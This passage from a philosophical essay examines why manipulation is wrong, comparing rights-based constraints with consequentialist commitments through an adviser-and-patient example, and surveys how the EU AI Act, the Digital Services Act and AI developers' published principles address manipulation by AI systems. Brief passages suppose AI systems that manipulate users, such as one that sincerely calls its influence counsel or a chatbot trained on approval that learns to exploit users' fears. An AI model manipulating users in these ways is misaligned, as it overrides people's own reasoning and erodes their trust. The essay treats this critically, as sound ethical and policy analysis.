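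Cohen goes further in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Some manipulation only puts a shy guest at ease. But Cohen's concept of manipulation is unusually broad. Someone who uses the word more narrowly can agree that putting the guest at ease is not wrong and still say that the adviser has wronged his patient.

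### Salespeople, boxers and a hostage taker

Perhaps the patient has no claim against manipulation in particular, and more familiar rights protect her instead. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues that manipulating someone is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right of hers against interference. Most philosophers instead explain the wrong by what manipulation does to a person's reasoning.

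Gibert's case rests on examples in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and, she thinks, does nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts her opponent about playing safe until he tries something reckless. A negotiator flatters the man across the table. Digging up something shameful from his past to unsettle him would be wrong, but she thinks that is because it infringes his other rights.

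Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that it needs a special justification. Many people do object to these tactics. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should seek an agreement that suits both rather than play on each other's weaknesses, and American football penalises unsportsmanlike conduct. Even where such tactics are acceptable, this may be because the participants have accepted a convention that allows them. Boxers, for example, may knock each other out, but knocking people out is still wrong by default.

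Gibert anticipates this reply and asks why it is still wrong to use the negotiator's shameful past if he has given up his claim against manipulation. Parmer answers that people often give up one claim while keeping others. If I let you into my house, you aren't trespassing, but I can still complain if you break down the door. So the negotiator can't complain of manipulation, but he can complain that his privacy was violated.

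The appeal to convention is convincing for boxers and fairly convincing for professional negotiators, who know what they are agreeing to. Parmer would extend it to the saleswoman, but it is weaker there. A customer who comes in for a tie may not know that the order in which she sees the stock is part of a contest, so it is hard to see when she agreed to take part.

Parmer raises a different case that is difficult for Gibert's view. Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that he has no chance with Sue. Gibert accepts that this is wrong and suggests that Tom has a right not to be misled. But she has no general theory of which rights we have against interference, and Parmer objects that she is adding this right to fit the case. It would also be surprising if people had a right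 not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated, since the two are so similar.

The dispute matters less in the patient's case than one might expect, because she already has a right to the information that bears on her treatment. Gibert can therefore condemn the adviser for withholding the death rate, though Gibert may struggle to find a right that he infringes by looking disappointed. If the adviser were a friend with no professional duties, or a company selling something, Gibert would have fewer rights to appeal to, and a general claim against manipulation would protect the decision-maker better than those rights would.

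### The bomber and her brother

Hardly anyone would say it is wrong for Irving to lie to Tonya, the captured bomber, when he interrogates her, though Kant thought lying was always wrong. Defenders of constraints can explain in two ways why he may trick her, and which explanation they choose affects who else he may trick.

One explanation is that Tonya has forfeited her claim. Parmer gives this explanation for one of Gibert's cases, in which a police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Gibert points out that nobody owes the man an apology, which suggests that he had no claim in the first place. But Parmer observes that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, and locking people up is certainly wrong by default.

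The other explanation is that Tonya still has her claim but the lives at stake outweigh it. To see the difference, suppose she has told Irving nothing, but her brother knows the address. He has done nothing wrong and doesn't believe his sister would hurt anyone. Irving can get the address only by pretending she is ill and asking for her. Since the brother has forfeited nothing, only the number of lives can justify the trick. Most people would probably accept it but also think Irving owes him an explanation afterwards.

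A threshold constraint is one that gives way when enough is at stake. On Pettit's account, respect can yield in this way to a greater good, such as saving innocent lives. Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Critics object that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If Irving may trick the brother to save ten people but not nine, it is hard to say what is special about the tenth. Larry Alexander has pointed out a stranger result. If nine people are in danger, someone might make the trick permissible by pushing a tenth into danger with them. There are replies to both objections, though neither is very satisfying. A vague threshold softens the first, since most moral limits are vague. We can deal with the second by refusing to count dangers that people create in order to reach the threshold.

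A threshold also threatens to bring back the weighing of autonomy against welfare that the constraint was supposed to exclude. If the constraint gives way at 1,000 units of welfare, the result for the patient is the same as if her loss of autonomy counted as 1,000 units, and the adviser may trick her once doing so would gain her more than that. She is safe from this only if her own good doesn't count towards the threshold at all. Feinberg's view implies that it doesn't. This is less extreme than it may sound, since medical ethics generally accepts that a doctor may not lie to a competent adult to get him to accept a blood transfusion that he refuses on religious grounds, even if he will die without it. Irving's case is different because other people would die.

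### Why not one trick to prevent five?

To stop a surgeon from manipulating five patients, an adviser who wants to maximise autonomy will frighten a sixth into complaining if there is no other way. An adviser who accepts a constraint against manipulation will allow the five violations rather than commit one. Nozick recognised that this seems irrational, because if violations are so bad, there should be as few of them as possible.

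Frances Kamm argues that it is wrong to kill one person to prevent more killings because of the person who would be used, not because each of us must keep our own record clean. In her example, a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and he can now stop it only by killing a sixth. If all that mattered was how many people he himself killed, he ought to kill the sixth, but it still seems wrong. We can change the case to one about manipulation. Suppose an adviser has posted misleading letters to five patients and can get them back only by playing an equally serious trick on a sixth. Here too, wanting a clean record would be a reason to trick her.

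That person has inviolability, a status that consists in what others are permitted to do to her. If the adviser were permitted to frighten the sixth patient, then anyone, including the five, could permissibly be manipulated whenever that reduced the total amount of manipulation. Everyone has a higher status if he isn't permitted to do it. The surgeon doesn't lower the status of the five by manipulating them, because he had no right to do so. Frightening the sixth patient would therefore save the five from mistreatment, which certainly matters, but it wouldn't save anyone's inviolability, and permitting it would weaken all six patients' claim against manipulation.

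Shelly Kagan objects that inviolability isn't the only status worth having. If others may do whatever is needed to protect me, I am more "saveable", and a permission to frighten one patient for the sake of five would make all of us more saveable. Kamm then has to show that inviolability matters more. Her argument can also look like wishful thinking, because it seems to infer that people have this status from how good it would be if they did. Thomas Nagel, who defended a similar argument, admitted that this is a curious way to reason but thought it might be legitimate in ethics.

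Darwall's account offers a simpler reply. The sixth patient demands of the adviser that he not manipulate her, and the five demand the same of the surgeon. The five would no doubt like the adviser's help too, but their claim against the surgeon doesn't entitle them to have the adviser wrong someone else. This explains why the constraint takes the form it does, provided one already accepts that people can make such demands. It won't persuade someone who thinks only results matter, though some who think so would still leave the sixth patient alone because they expect a firm rule to have better results.

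### Advisers who misapply the constraint or reject it

Breakey (2023) describes a discussion in which Anna gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true. She steers the conversation away from other facts that she expects would mislead him. Breakey thinks she is manipulating Bob, even though he wanted the discussion and everything she told him was true.

Anna may be entirely sincere, and so may the adviser who leaves out the death rate because he believes the patient would make too much of it. He accepts the constraint and would be ashamed to break it, but he thinks he is helping her see clearly. A better character won't necessarily prevent this mistake, because the more he cares about her, the more the omission will feel like kindness. Byrnes fears that AI systems might make the same mistake and go on calling their influence counsel even as it changed what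 people want.

Korsgaard's test gives a sincere adviser some help because he can use it without settling what manipulation is. He can ask himself whether he would be willing to tell the patient what he is doing and why. Anna would find it awkward to say, "There are some facts I'm keeping from you because you'd misread them." If she did say it, Bob could ask to hear them. But the adviser will think to apply the test only if he already suspects himself. Open pressure can also pass the test. Irving could announce that he will sulk if Tonya does Y, and his sulking would work just as well.

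The constraint gives no protection against someone who rejects it. A swindler doesn't care about the patient's claim, and a conscientious adviser who thinks that only the patient's welfare matters may have considered the question carefully and decided that she has no such claim. If she does have one, both of them wrong her. She may be entitled to an apology or compensation, which she wouldn't be in Nowheresville, but she can ask for it only if she finds out what they did.

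She also can't easily tell which kind of adviser she has. On Pettit's account, respect depends on what a person would do in circumstances that may never arise, so an adviser who respects her and one who is honest only while she agrees with him may tell her the same things. Pettit takes from Hegel the example of a master who talks to his slave as an equal. The master may mean it, but both know he could go back to giving orders as soon as they disagreed, so the slave has to watch what he says. Pettit doubts that people with this much power can give it up reliably enough for those beneath them to believe they have, and concludes that the law has to limit it.

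## Commitments adopted for their results

An adviser who thinks that only results matter still has a reason to commit himself to honesty if his patients would do better over his whole career when he never manipulates anyone than when he decides case by case. Once committed, he doesn't ask whether a particular patient would gain from a trick. With patients, he behaves just like someone who thinks honesty is owed to them for its own sake, but he has a different reason and may stop in different circumstances.

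The idea is old among utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, cites John Austin's 1832 remark that no sound utilitarian ever wanted a lover to kiss his mistress with an eye to the common good. Henry Sidgwick later wrote that the end by which we judge conduct need not be the end we have in mind when we act. Both men distinguished what makes an action right from how a person should decide what to do.

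### Benefits that calculation destroys

Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan developed this distinction in their 1986 paper "Restrictive Consequentialism". They ask how often a consequentialist should calculate, meaning work out the results of each option before choosing. Calculating is slow and people do it badly, but these reasons for restricting it apply only until someone can do it quickly and well.

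Other benefits can't be secured by calculation, even by someone who calculates perfectly. Pettit and Brennan call these benefits "calculatively elusive". Spontaneity is an example, since someone who works out whether a spontaneous remark would be for the best can no longer make one. To get such benefits, a person has to act from something else, such as a habit, a trait of character or a commitment.

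A man who values spontaneity can still monitor himself lightly and show restraint at funerals, and he will be spontaneous most of the time. But even light monitoring destroys some benefits, which Pettit and Brennan call "calculatively vulnerable". If I keep a promise to you only as long as I keep checking and finding that it is for the best, you can't count on the promise, even if I always find that it is. To make it reliable, I have to stop checking. So a person who cares only about results can have good reason to bind himself in a way that stops him from consulting them.

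Pettit's more recent account leaves more room for supervision. He recommends handing control to a disposition such as friendship or respect while standing by to take it back if a "red flag" goes up. For example, you would help a friend move apartments without working out whether it is for the best, but you would think again if the friend wanted help moving a body. Bernard Williams had objected that people who watch for exceptions in this way have "one thought too many" to be real friends. Pettit answers that they don't have to check for red flags each time, just as someone can sleep soundly and still wake up when the smoke alarm rings.

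Pettit says that a red flag goes up when following the disposition seems likely to jeopardise the good overall. An adviser whose patient is about to refuse a life-saving operation may well think that it does, and then he abandons his commitment just when she needs it. The commitment protects her only if dangers to other people count as red flags and benefits to her, however large, don't.

### Security against a well-meaning adviser

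Two years after the paper with Brennan, Pettit applied the idea to rights in *The consequentialist can recognise rights* (1988). He argued that security against interference is a great benefit, and that nobody has it if others decide afresh each time whether to interfere. Suppose an adviser asks himself at every appointment whether to manipulate his patient, and always concludes that he shouldn't. She has escaped manipulation only because his calculations have favoured her so far. To make her secure, he has to treat her right to decide as settling the matter, even when violating it would do more good. So anyone who wants people to have this security has to give them rights.

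An adviser who would deceive his patient whenever he thought it would do her good is like Pettit's fair-weather friend. *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review of Pettit's 2015 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that someone who tells you the truth only because it suits her could deceive you as soon as it served her interests. The adviser's motive is kinder, but his patient is also exposed to deception.

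According to Pettit, the patient can benefit from her adviser's commitment without knowing about it. If you find out years later that a colleague helped you out of friendship, you learn about something good that you already had. Security in this sense is a fact about the adviser rather than a feeling in the patient. The distinction matters because a skilled manipulator can easily produce the feeling.

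Pettit also doubts that anyone could increase respect in the world by being disrespectful, since that would require changing other people's dispositions as well as their behaviour. Frightening a sixth patient into complaining about a surgeon might stop the surgeon from tricking five others, but it wouldn't make him respect them. That seems right. But the five would still avoid being tricked, and anyone who judges by results has to count that too.

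In *Non-consequentialism and Political Philosophy*, Pettit (2001) argues against Robert Nozick that some people who think they are defending rights for their own sake may really be relying on results. Suppose a fascist group is becoming popular and would silence many people if it grew. A state could protect free speech overall by silencing the group now, but on Nozick's view it may not do so. One might defend this view by saying that officials would abuse the power to make such exceptions, or that citizens need to be confident that they don't live at the state's mercy. Pettit points out that both arguments appeal to results. Someone who thinks the patient has a claim apart from any results needs a different argument, such as one about people's authority over their own lives.

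Thomas Nagel gives a reason to want an intrinsic defence in "Types of Intuition", published in the London Review of Books. He writes that violating a person's rights seems wrong in itself, and not just because it breaks a strict rule that is useful to society, though he asks whether this impression might be an illusion built into our psychology. A patient who discovers the trick will certainly complain that the adviser wronged her, and will hardly complain that he weakened a valuable practice. Pettit can explain part of her complaint, because she in particular lacked the security she was entitled to expect. But on his view this loss could still in principle be outweighed.

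### A rule for an overconfident adviser

Suppose again that the patient has a 70% chance of choosing the better treatment, which is worth 10 units to her. Her adviser always thinks he has a 90% chance of being right. In half his cases he does, but in the other half his chance is only 40%, perhaps because he likes operating and overrates it for patients who are less ill. He can't tell the two kinds of case apart.

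| What the adviser does | Right 90% of the time in half his cases, 40% in the rest | Right 90% of the time in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Never steers | 7 | 7 |
| Steers at his discretion | 6.5 | 9 |
| Steers only where he really is reliable | 8 | 9 |

Whenever this adviser considers steering a patient, he expects her to gain 2 units. But steering yields 9 units in half his cases and 4 in the rest, an average of 6.5, which leaves his patients half a unit worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. Calculating more carefully won't help him, because he will still start from the mistaken belief that he is 90% likely to be right. A rule against steering does help, because he can adopt it on the basis of his whole record, in which he is right 65% of the time and his patients 70%.

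Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, defends rules of this kind in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He says that people run on "corrupted hardware", so someone's feeling that it would be righteous and altruistic to seize power may be poor evidence that the tribe would benefit. He therefore suggests the rule that, for the good of the tribe, you should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The rule sounds contradictory until we notice that "would benefit" can only mean "seems to me likely to benefit".

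In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky asks about things we shouldn't do even if they seem right, and also considers an AI whose goals its builders haven't finished. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* gives the example of robbing a bank to fund a good cause, and says that such rules protect people from their own cleverness. Cleverness is a danger in an adviser because a clever one will find better reasons why the patient in front of him is an exception. The adviser's record is enough evidence of this, without any account of how humans evolved.

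But if he really has a 90% chance of being right in every case, the rule leaves each patient 2 units worse off, and his fallibility no longer gives him a reason to keep it. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no biases, who would not need everyday moral rules. The closer an adviser is to being an archangel, the more the case for the rule depends on the benefit of security.

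Security may not have to be worth much to justify the rule. Suppose the reliable adviser would ever want to steer only one patient in 20. Under the rule, that patient loses 2 units, an average of 0.1 units per patient, while all 20 are secure. If the right treatment were worth 100 units to her, she would lose 20, but the average loss would still be only 1 unit. So the rule can be justified even when the patient he would steer loses more from it than she gains. But if the benefit of the right treatment were large enough, the average loss would exceed the value of each patient's security, and the rule would no longer be justified.

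This argument assumes that patients lose all their security if the adviser is willing to make even rare exceptions. Pettit's reasoning supports that, since every patient then depends on the adviser's judgment. But a patient surely has less to fear from an adviser who would trick one person in 20 than from one who would trick half of them. If security comes in degrees, rare exceptions take away less of it, and a strict rule has a smaller advantage. Nobody has measured how much such security is worth.

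### Why not make an exception?

J. J. C. Smart thought it irrational to keep a useful rule when breaking it would be better, and in 1956 he called this "rule-worship". He accepted that people could follow rules of thumb when they were short of time or might be biased. But he found it monstrous to suppose that we should obey a rule even after we had worked out the consequences, were fully confident of our own impartiality, and had found that breaking it would be better.

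The overconfident adviser has complete faith in his own impartiality in every case, even those where he is right only 40% of the time, so he can't use that faith to decide when to break the rule. Smart's objection is stronger if the adviser has another way to tell. Suppose a colleague reviews each case and can say, with 80% accuracy, whether the adviser is reliable in it. If the adviser steers only when the colleague says he is reliable, his patients get 7.5 units on average, half a unit more than under the strict rule. In this example, patients do better with exceptions than under the strict rule whenever the colleague's accuracy is above 60%.

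The better rule then seems to be "never steer a patient unless a colleague confirms that you are reliable". But this rule will also give the wrong result in some cases, so it needs an exception too. In 1965 David Lyons argued that if we keep improving a rule like this, it will end up requiring exactly what case-by-case calculation requires. The rule has then collapsed, because it no longer forbids anything that calculation would permit.

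Defenders of rules, such as Brad Hooker, reply that a moral rule must be one that ordinary people can learn and live by. An adviser may misapply a rule with 20 exceptions, even if a perfect calculator would get it right every time. Each exception also leaves more room for bias, since he might choose a colleague who likes operating as much as he does. And patients will find it harder to trust a rule if they can't tell a proper exception from an abuse. These are good reasons for human advisers to keep their rules simple, but weaker reasons for a system that can apply a very complicated rule without mistakes. Even with such a system, the patient would be secure only in the cases that the exceptions don't cover.

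In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) defends lasting commitments by their results, but he doesn't think rules should hold no matter what. He says that following the best rules "though the heavens fall" is no more plausible than doing justice though the heavens fall.

### Exceptions that nobody discovers

Sidgwick suggested in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it can be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do or recommend openly. He saw that this doctrine would do harm if everyone knew about it, so he concluded that it should also stay fairly secret. Williams later called this attitude "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors who thought they knew what was best for the people they ruled.

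An adviser who agrees with Sidgwick might defend the rule against manipulation in public, follow it with 19 patients, and trick the twentieth when he is sure nobody will find out. If security is only a feeling, none of the 20 has lost anything, and the twentieth has gained 2 units. The rule would then protect patients only from tricks that somebody might discover, so it would offer little protection against skilled manipulators.

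On Pettit's account, however, all 20 have lost something, because each depends on the adviser's judgment without knowing it. If security is worth 0.5 units to each patient, they lose 10 units in all from the adviser's willingness to make secret exceptions and gain 2. (If the twentieth patient stood to gain 20 units, the secret exception would bring a net gain.) This is a good answer if we accept that security has value even when nobody notices its absence. Pettit allows that goods like security may be valuable in themselves or as part of a wider good such as welfare. Either way, someone who thinks only experiences matter will reject the answer.

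Patients can read Sidgwick's reasoning too. If they know that advisers find it persuasive, they will expect secret exceptions, and never having heard of one won't reassure them. The adviser may also be wrong to think that nobody will find out.

### A commitment that stops paying

Railton's best-known example is Juan, a devoted husband. When a friend asks how his devotion fits with his moral views, Juan says the world is a better place when people can care for each other in this way. He doesn't ask what is best overall each time he does something for his wife, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist. Railton accepts that Juan's devotion will sometimes lead him to do something that doesn't have the best results, but thinks Juan may still be right to have that character.

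An adviser like Juan never considers tricking the patient in front of him, and would give up his honesty only if he became convinced that it was bad for his patients in general. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this doesn't solve the problem in friendship, because the conditions that govern the commitment matter too, and not only what a person is thinking when he acts. Someone who would end a friendship as soon as it stopped being for the best isn't much of a friend, however warmly he behaves until then. The patient could similarly complain that her adviser is honest with her only as long as he believes honesty is good for his patients in general.

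Her complaint is more serious the more often he reconsiders his commitment to honesty. If he reconsiders it whenever a patient is difficult, he has no commitment. If he reviews it every five years, using the results of hundreds of patients, nothing about her case can cause him to drop it, and until the next review she is about as safe with him as she would be with a Kantian. He also couldn't drop his honesty overnight. Pettit observes that we can cultivate our dispositions over time but may have no control over them in a particular choice.

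But suppose better training makes the adviser right 90% of the time in all his cases. At his next review he finds that honesty now leaves each patient 2 units worse off, and he will keep his commitment only if he thinks their security is worth more than that. If he drops it and tells his patients, they can be on their guard or find another doctor, and his tricks will work less well. If he doesn't tell them, he is making Sidgwick's secret exceptions.

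A Kantian doctor might also abandon his commitment, since people do change their minds about ethics, but he would need an argument that patients have no claim to honesty. Getting better at his job wouldn't give him a reason to start manipulating them, though it might give an adviser like Juan one.

### Refusing to be persuaded

The patient can also make her own commitment by deciding in advance that nobody will argue her into certain things. She doesn't need to know anything about her adviser's motives to keep it. Scott Alexander defends this policy in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once they've heard a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but then decided that it would be a terrible idea for most people to learn it.

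When Alexander was younger, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrite ancient history, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he now accepts what the professors say. If someone gives him a brilliant argument that the professors are mistaken, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

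This policy isn't irrational. If false arguments in some field convince a person as often as true ones do, being convinced isn't evidence that an argument is true, and she should keep her earlier beliefs. The overconfident adviser is in the same position, since he feels equally sure whether he is right 90% or 40% of the time. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves the policy for unfamiliar fields full of deceptive arguments. But he thinks people who are worse at arguing need it more widely, because a politician or a smooth-talking partner could otherwise talk them into anything.

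The drawback is that the patient will refuse good arguments along with bad ones. Suppose that over the years people give her 100 arguments for drastic steps, such as stopping her treatment or handing over her savings. She can't fault any of them, but only 10 are right. She gains 20 units by acting on a right one and loses 10 by acting on a wrong one. If she acts on all of them, she gains 200 units and loses 900, a net loss of 700. If she refuses them all, she avoids that loss but gives up the 200 units from the good arguments.

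With these odds, refusing every argument is better than accepting every argument unless accepting a right one helps her more than nine times as much as accepting a wrong one harms her. She can't rely on the gains the speaker promises, because he can promise as much as he likes. Alexander mentions a man who accepted fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite sacrifice.

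Distrusting arguments also harms other people. Alexander thinks that those who never learn this distrust are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but that they are also the only people who can discover that something basic is wrong and make the discovery well enough known for others to consider it. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis had good figures showing that hand-washing saved women from dying after childbirth, but many doctors dismissed the idea. Alexander admires modern doctors for ignoring exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, until other researchers have confirmed them. That works because medical institutions keep examining the evidence while individual doctors wait.

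A law student who commented on the essay gave an example in which stubbornness may have worked better than argument. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, and some of the country's most admired judges found the arguments for it convincing. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether he had seen through the arguments or was unwilling to be moved by them.

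A policy like this protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. If an adviser has spent months convincing the patient that cautious doctors are cowards, and she then resolves not to let anyone argue her out of her opinions, she protects the belief he gave her. He can also use her rule against her, for instance by getting someone she distrusts to argue for the treatment he doesn't want her to have. And the policy helps little with questions on which she has no settled view, such as how much she values a longer life compared with time at home.

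A rule about how she decides may serve the patient better than a rule about what she believes. The judge who faced a calculating prosecutor did better by refusing to convict unless she was 90% sure, because the prosecutor then had to give her more informative evidence. The patient could resolve to wait until at least the next day before agreeing to any operation, and to see a doctor her adviser didn't recommend first. A good argument will usually still be good a week later, so she loses less by following this rule than by refusing to listen. An adviser who knows her rule will be tempted to say the operation is urgent. If she makes an exception for urgent cases, he can get it by lying, but if she doesn't, the delay may kill her when he is telling the truth.

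## How laws and AI developers have turned the grounds into rules

The patient can make a rule for herself, such as waiting a day before she agrees to an operation, and drop it if it works badly. A lawmaker or an AI developer has to write one rule for millions of people, and the evidence needed to decide whether an influencer has broken it depends on the ground behind the rule. If manipulation is wrong because it hurts people, there has to be evidence of an injury, but if it is wrong because people have a claim to decide for themselves, evidence of how the influencer got the decision is enough.

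### Harm in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices* chapter bans some manipulation by AI systems. To enforce the ban, a regulator must show that a system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must also have made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must have caused, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

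If the patient's adviser is an AI system that mentions only the survival figure, she might agree to an operation she would otherwise have refused, and live longer. The system would have impaired her ability to make an informed decision without doing her significant harm, which in the EU AI Act means a sufficiently important adverse effect on things like health or finances. A regulator could argue that an operation with some risk of death was reasonably likely to harm her, but that argument becomes weaker as the system's judgment improves.

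The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treat significant harm as a separate component of the ban. One of their examples of a lawful system is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking, since the health benefits outweigh the temporary unpleasantness of quitting. The guidelines aren't binding, according to Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026), so a court could take a stricter view of the chatbot, though the wording of the ban gives it little reason to. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 29* (2024), common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation, provided they comply with other laws.

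In *Regulating the Unseen*, Denemark (2025) examines how the ban applies to disinformation and finds the notion of significant harm ambiguous. One difficulty is that a false story that slightly shifts a million people's votes may not harm any particular person.

The Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act covered only systems meant to change behaviour. The final version also covers systems that have that effect unintentionally, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. If a chatbot trained on users' approval learns to exploit their fears, a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone at the company intended this. The company could still argue that the chatbot wasn't "purposefully" manipulative, a word the final version uses.

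It is also hard to prove that a particular person would otherwise have decided differently. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the openly persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. If it put nobody off sponsored books, it changed the choice of about 56% of those who ended up with one (34.4 of the 61.2 percentage points). The figure for the chatbot that hid its persuasion is only about 34%, so one of its customers couldn't show that it had probably changed her choice, even with the whole experiment as evidence. A regulator has an easier task, because the ban also covers effects on groups.

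The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left its ban on manipulative AI unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both have applied since 2 December, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers justify the new bans partly by the victims' dignity and personal autonomy. To enforce the ban on intimate images, a regulator has to show that the person didn't consent, but not that the image harmed her. The same article of the Act therefore protects people's control over their intimate images unless they waive it themselves, but protects control over their decisions only against significant harm.

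The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act comes closer to recognising that people have a claim to make their own decisions. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule doesn't require harm, so a platform that keeps asking a user to change a setting she has already chosen may break it even if the other setting would suit her better. But it doesn't cover a chatbot that isn't part of a platform, or practices already covered by EU law on data protection or unfair commercial practices. Most sales tricks aimed at consumers fall under the law on commercial practices, where a regulator typically has to show that the trick was likely to change an average consumer's decision.

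### Two rights that lawmakers could add

Sunstein (2022) argues in *Manipulation As Theft* that Kantians and welfarists can both accept a moral right not to be manipulated, for different reasons. He is more cautious about a legal right, partly because manipulation is hard to define. He would start by banning the most egregious cases, including some that don't count as fraud or deception, because he considers them a form of theft.

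The comparison with theft could support a stronger rule than Sunstein draws from it. A man who steals his neighbour's cigarettes is a thief even if the neighbour's health improves, and the law could likewise prohibit manipulation that benefits the person manipulated. But Sunstein prioritises cases by their effect on welfare, so a well-informed adviser whose manipulation helps his patients would be a low priority.

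In 2021, Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg discussed a different right, a legal right to mental integrity. It would forbid significant interference with a person's mind without her consent, just as the right to bodily integrity forbids such interference with her body. They distinguish three arguments for it. One appeals to intuitions about particular cases, another to new technologies that make interference easier, and the third to consistency, since it is hard to explain why the law should protect our bodies in this way but not our minds. A surgeon who operates on a patient without her consent violates her right to bodily integrity even if he cures her, and interference with her mind could likewise violate a parallel right even if it helped her.

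It is hard to say what counts as interference. Beata's spray, which removes Andrew's desire for caffeine, surely does. But any conversation changes the listener's mind, usually without her consent to each change, and a law that required such consent would forbid most of ordinary life. The table applies each rule to an AI adviser that tricks the patient into an operation that goes well.

| Rule | What someone has to show | Would it cover the AI adviser? |
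|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique, a changed decision and significant harm | Probably not |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | An interface that deceives, manipulates or impairs free and informed decisions | Only if the adviser is part of an online platform |
| Sunstein's legal right | An egregious case of manipulation | Probably not at first |
| Right to mental integrity | Significant interference with the mind, without consent | Yes, if leaving out the death rate counts as significant interference |

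### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out how they should behave and why. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also suggests a check for Claude to use on itself. If it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, or expects that she would be upset to find out, it may well be manipulating her. The condition about comfort resembles the test that Korsgaard draws from Kant. The condition about upset is weaker, because someone skilled enough at influencing people can expect them not to be upset.

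Anthropic gives both intrinsic and instrumental reasons. It says users have a right to make decisions about their own lives and to reach conclusions by their own reasoning, which sounds like an intrinsic reason. Its instrumental reasons are that manipulation could destroy people's trust in Claude, and that a system that talks to so many people could distort a whole society's thinking by nudging each person a little. The second applies even if Claude's views are correct. Anthropic doesn't include honesty on its short list of absolute limits but describes it as close to one, so in practice honesty works much like a constraint with a very high threshold.

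One passage is narrower than the general rule against manipulation. It bars companies that build products on Claude from having it manipulate users against their interests, which taken alone would leave room for manipulation in users' interests. The general rule prohibits both.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models never to steer users to serve the model's own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. It explains that people need accurate information to make the decisions that are right for them, and need to trust that the assistant is only trying to serve their interests. This is mostly an instrumental defence, close to Mill's argument from knowledge. OpenAI also commits to not letting anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy, because it thinks humanity should stay in control of AI.

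A ban on having an agenda fits a salesman better than a devoted doctor, because the patient's adviser could sincerely say that his only agenda is her recovery. A separate default in the Model Spec stops an AI in his position from misleading users, including by withholding information, such as the death rate, that would materially change their understanding.

Leaders of these companies argued publicly in November 2026 about whether people should ever hand over decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, do so. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such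 as driving a car. On Varelius's view of delegation, people can hand over even a large decision without losing their autonomy, as long as nobody manipulated them into it.

### Testing models for respect

A company's published principles describe how it wants its models to behave, and tests are needed to find out whether they do. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each kind. Another model marked the replies out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

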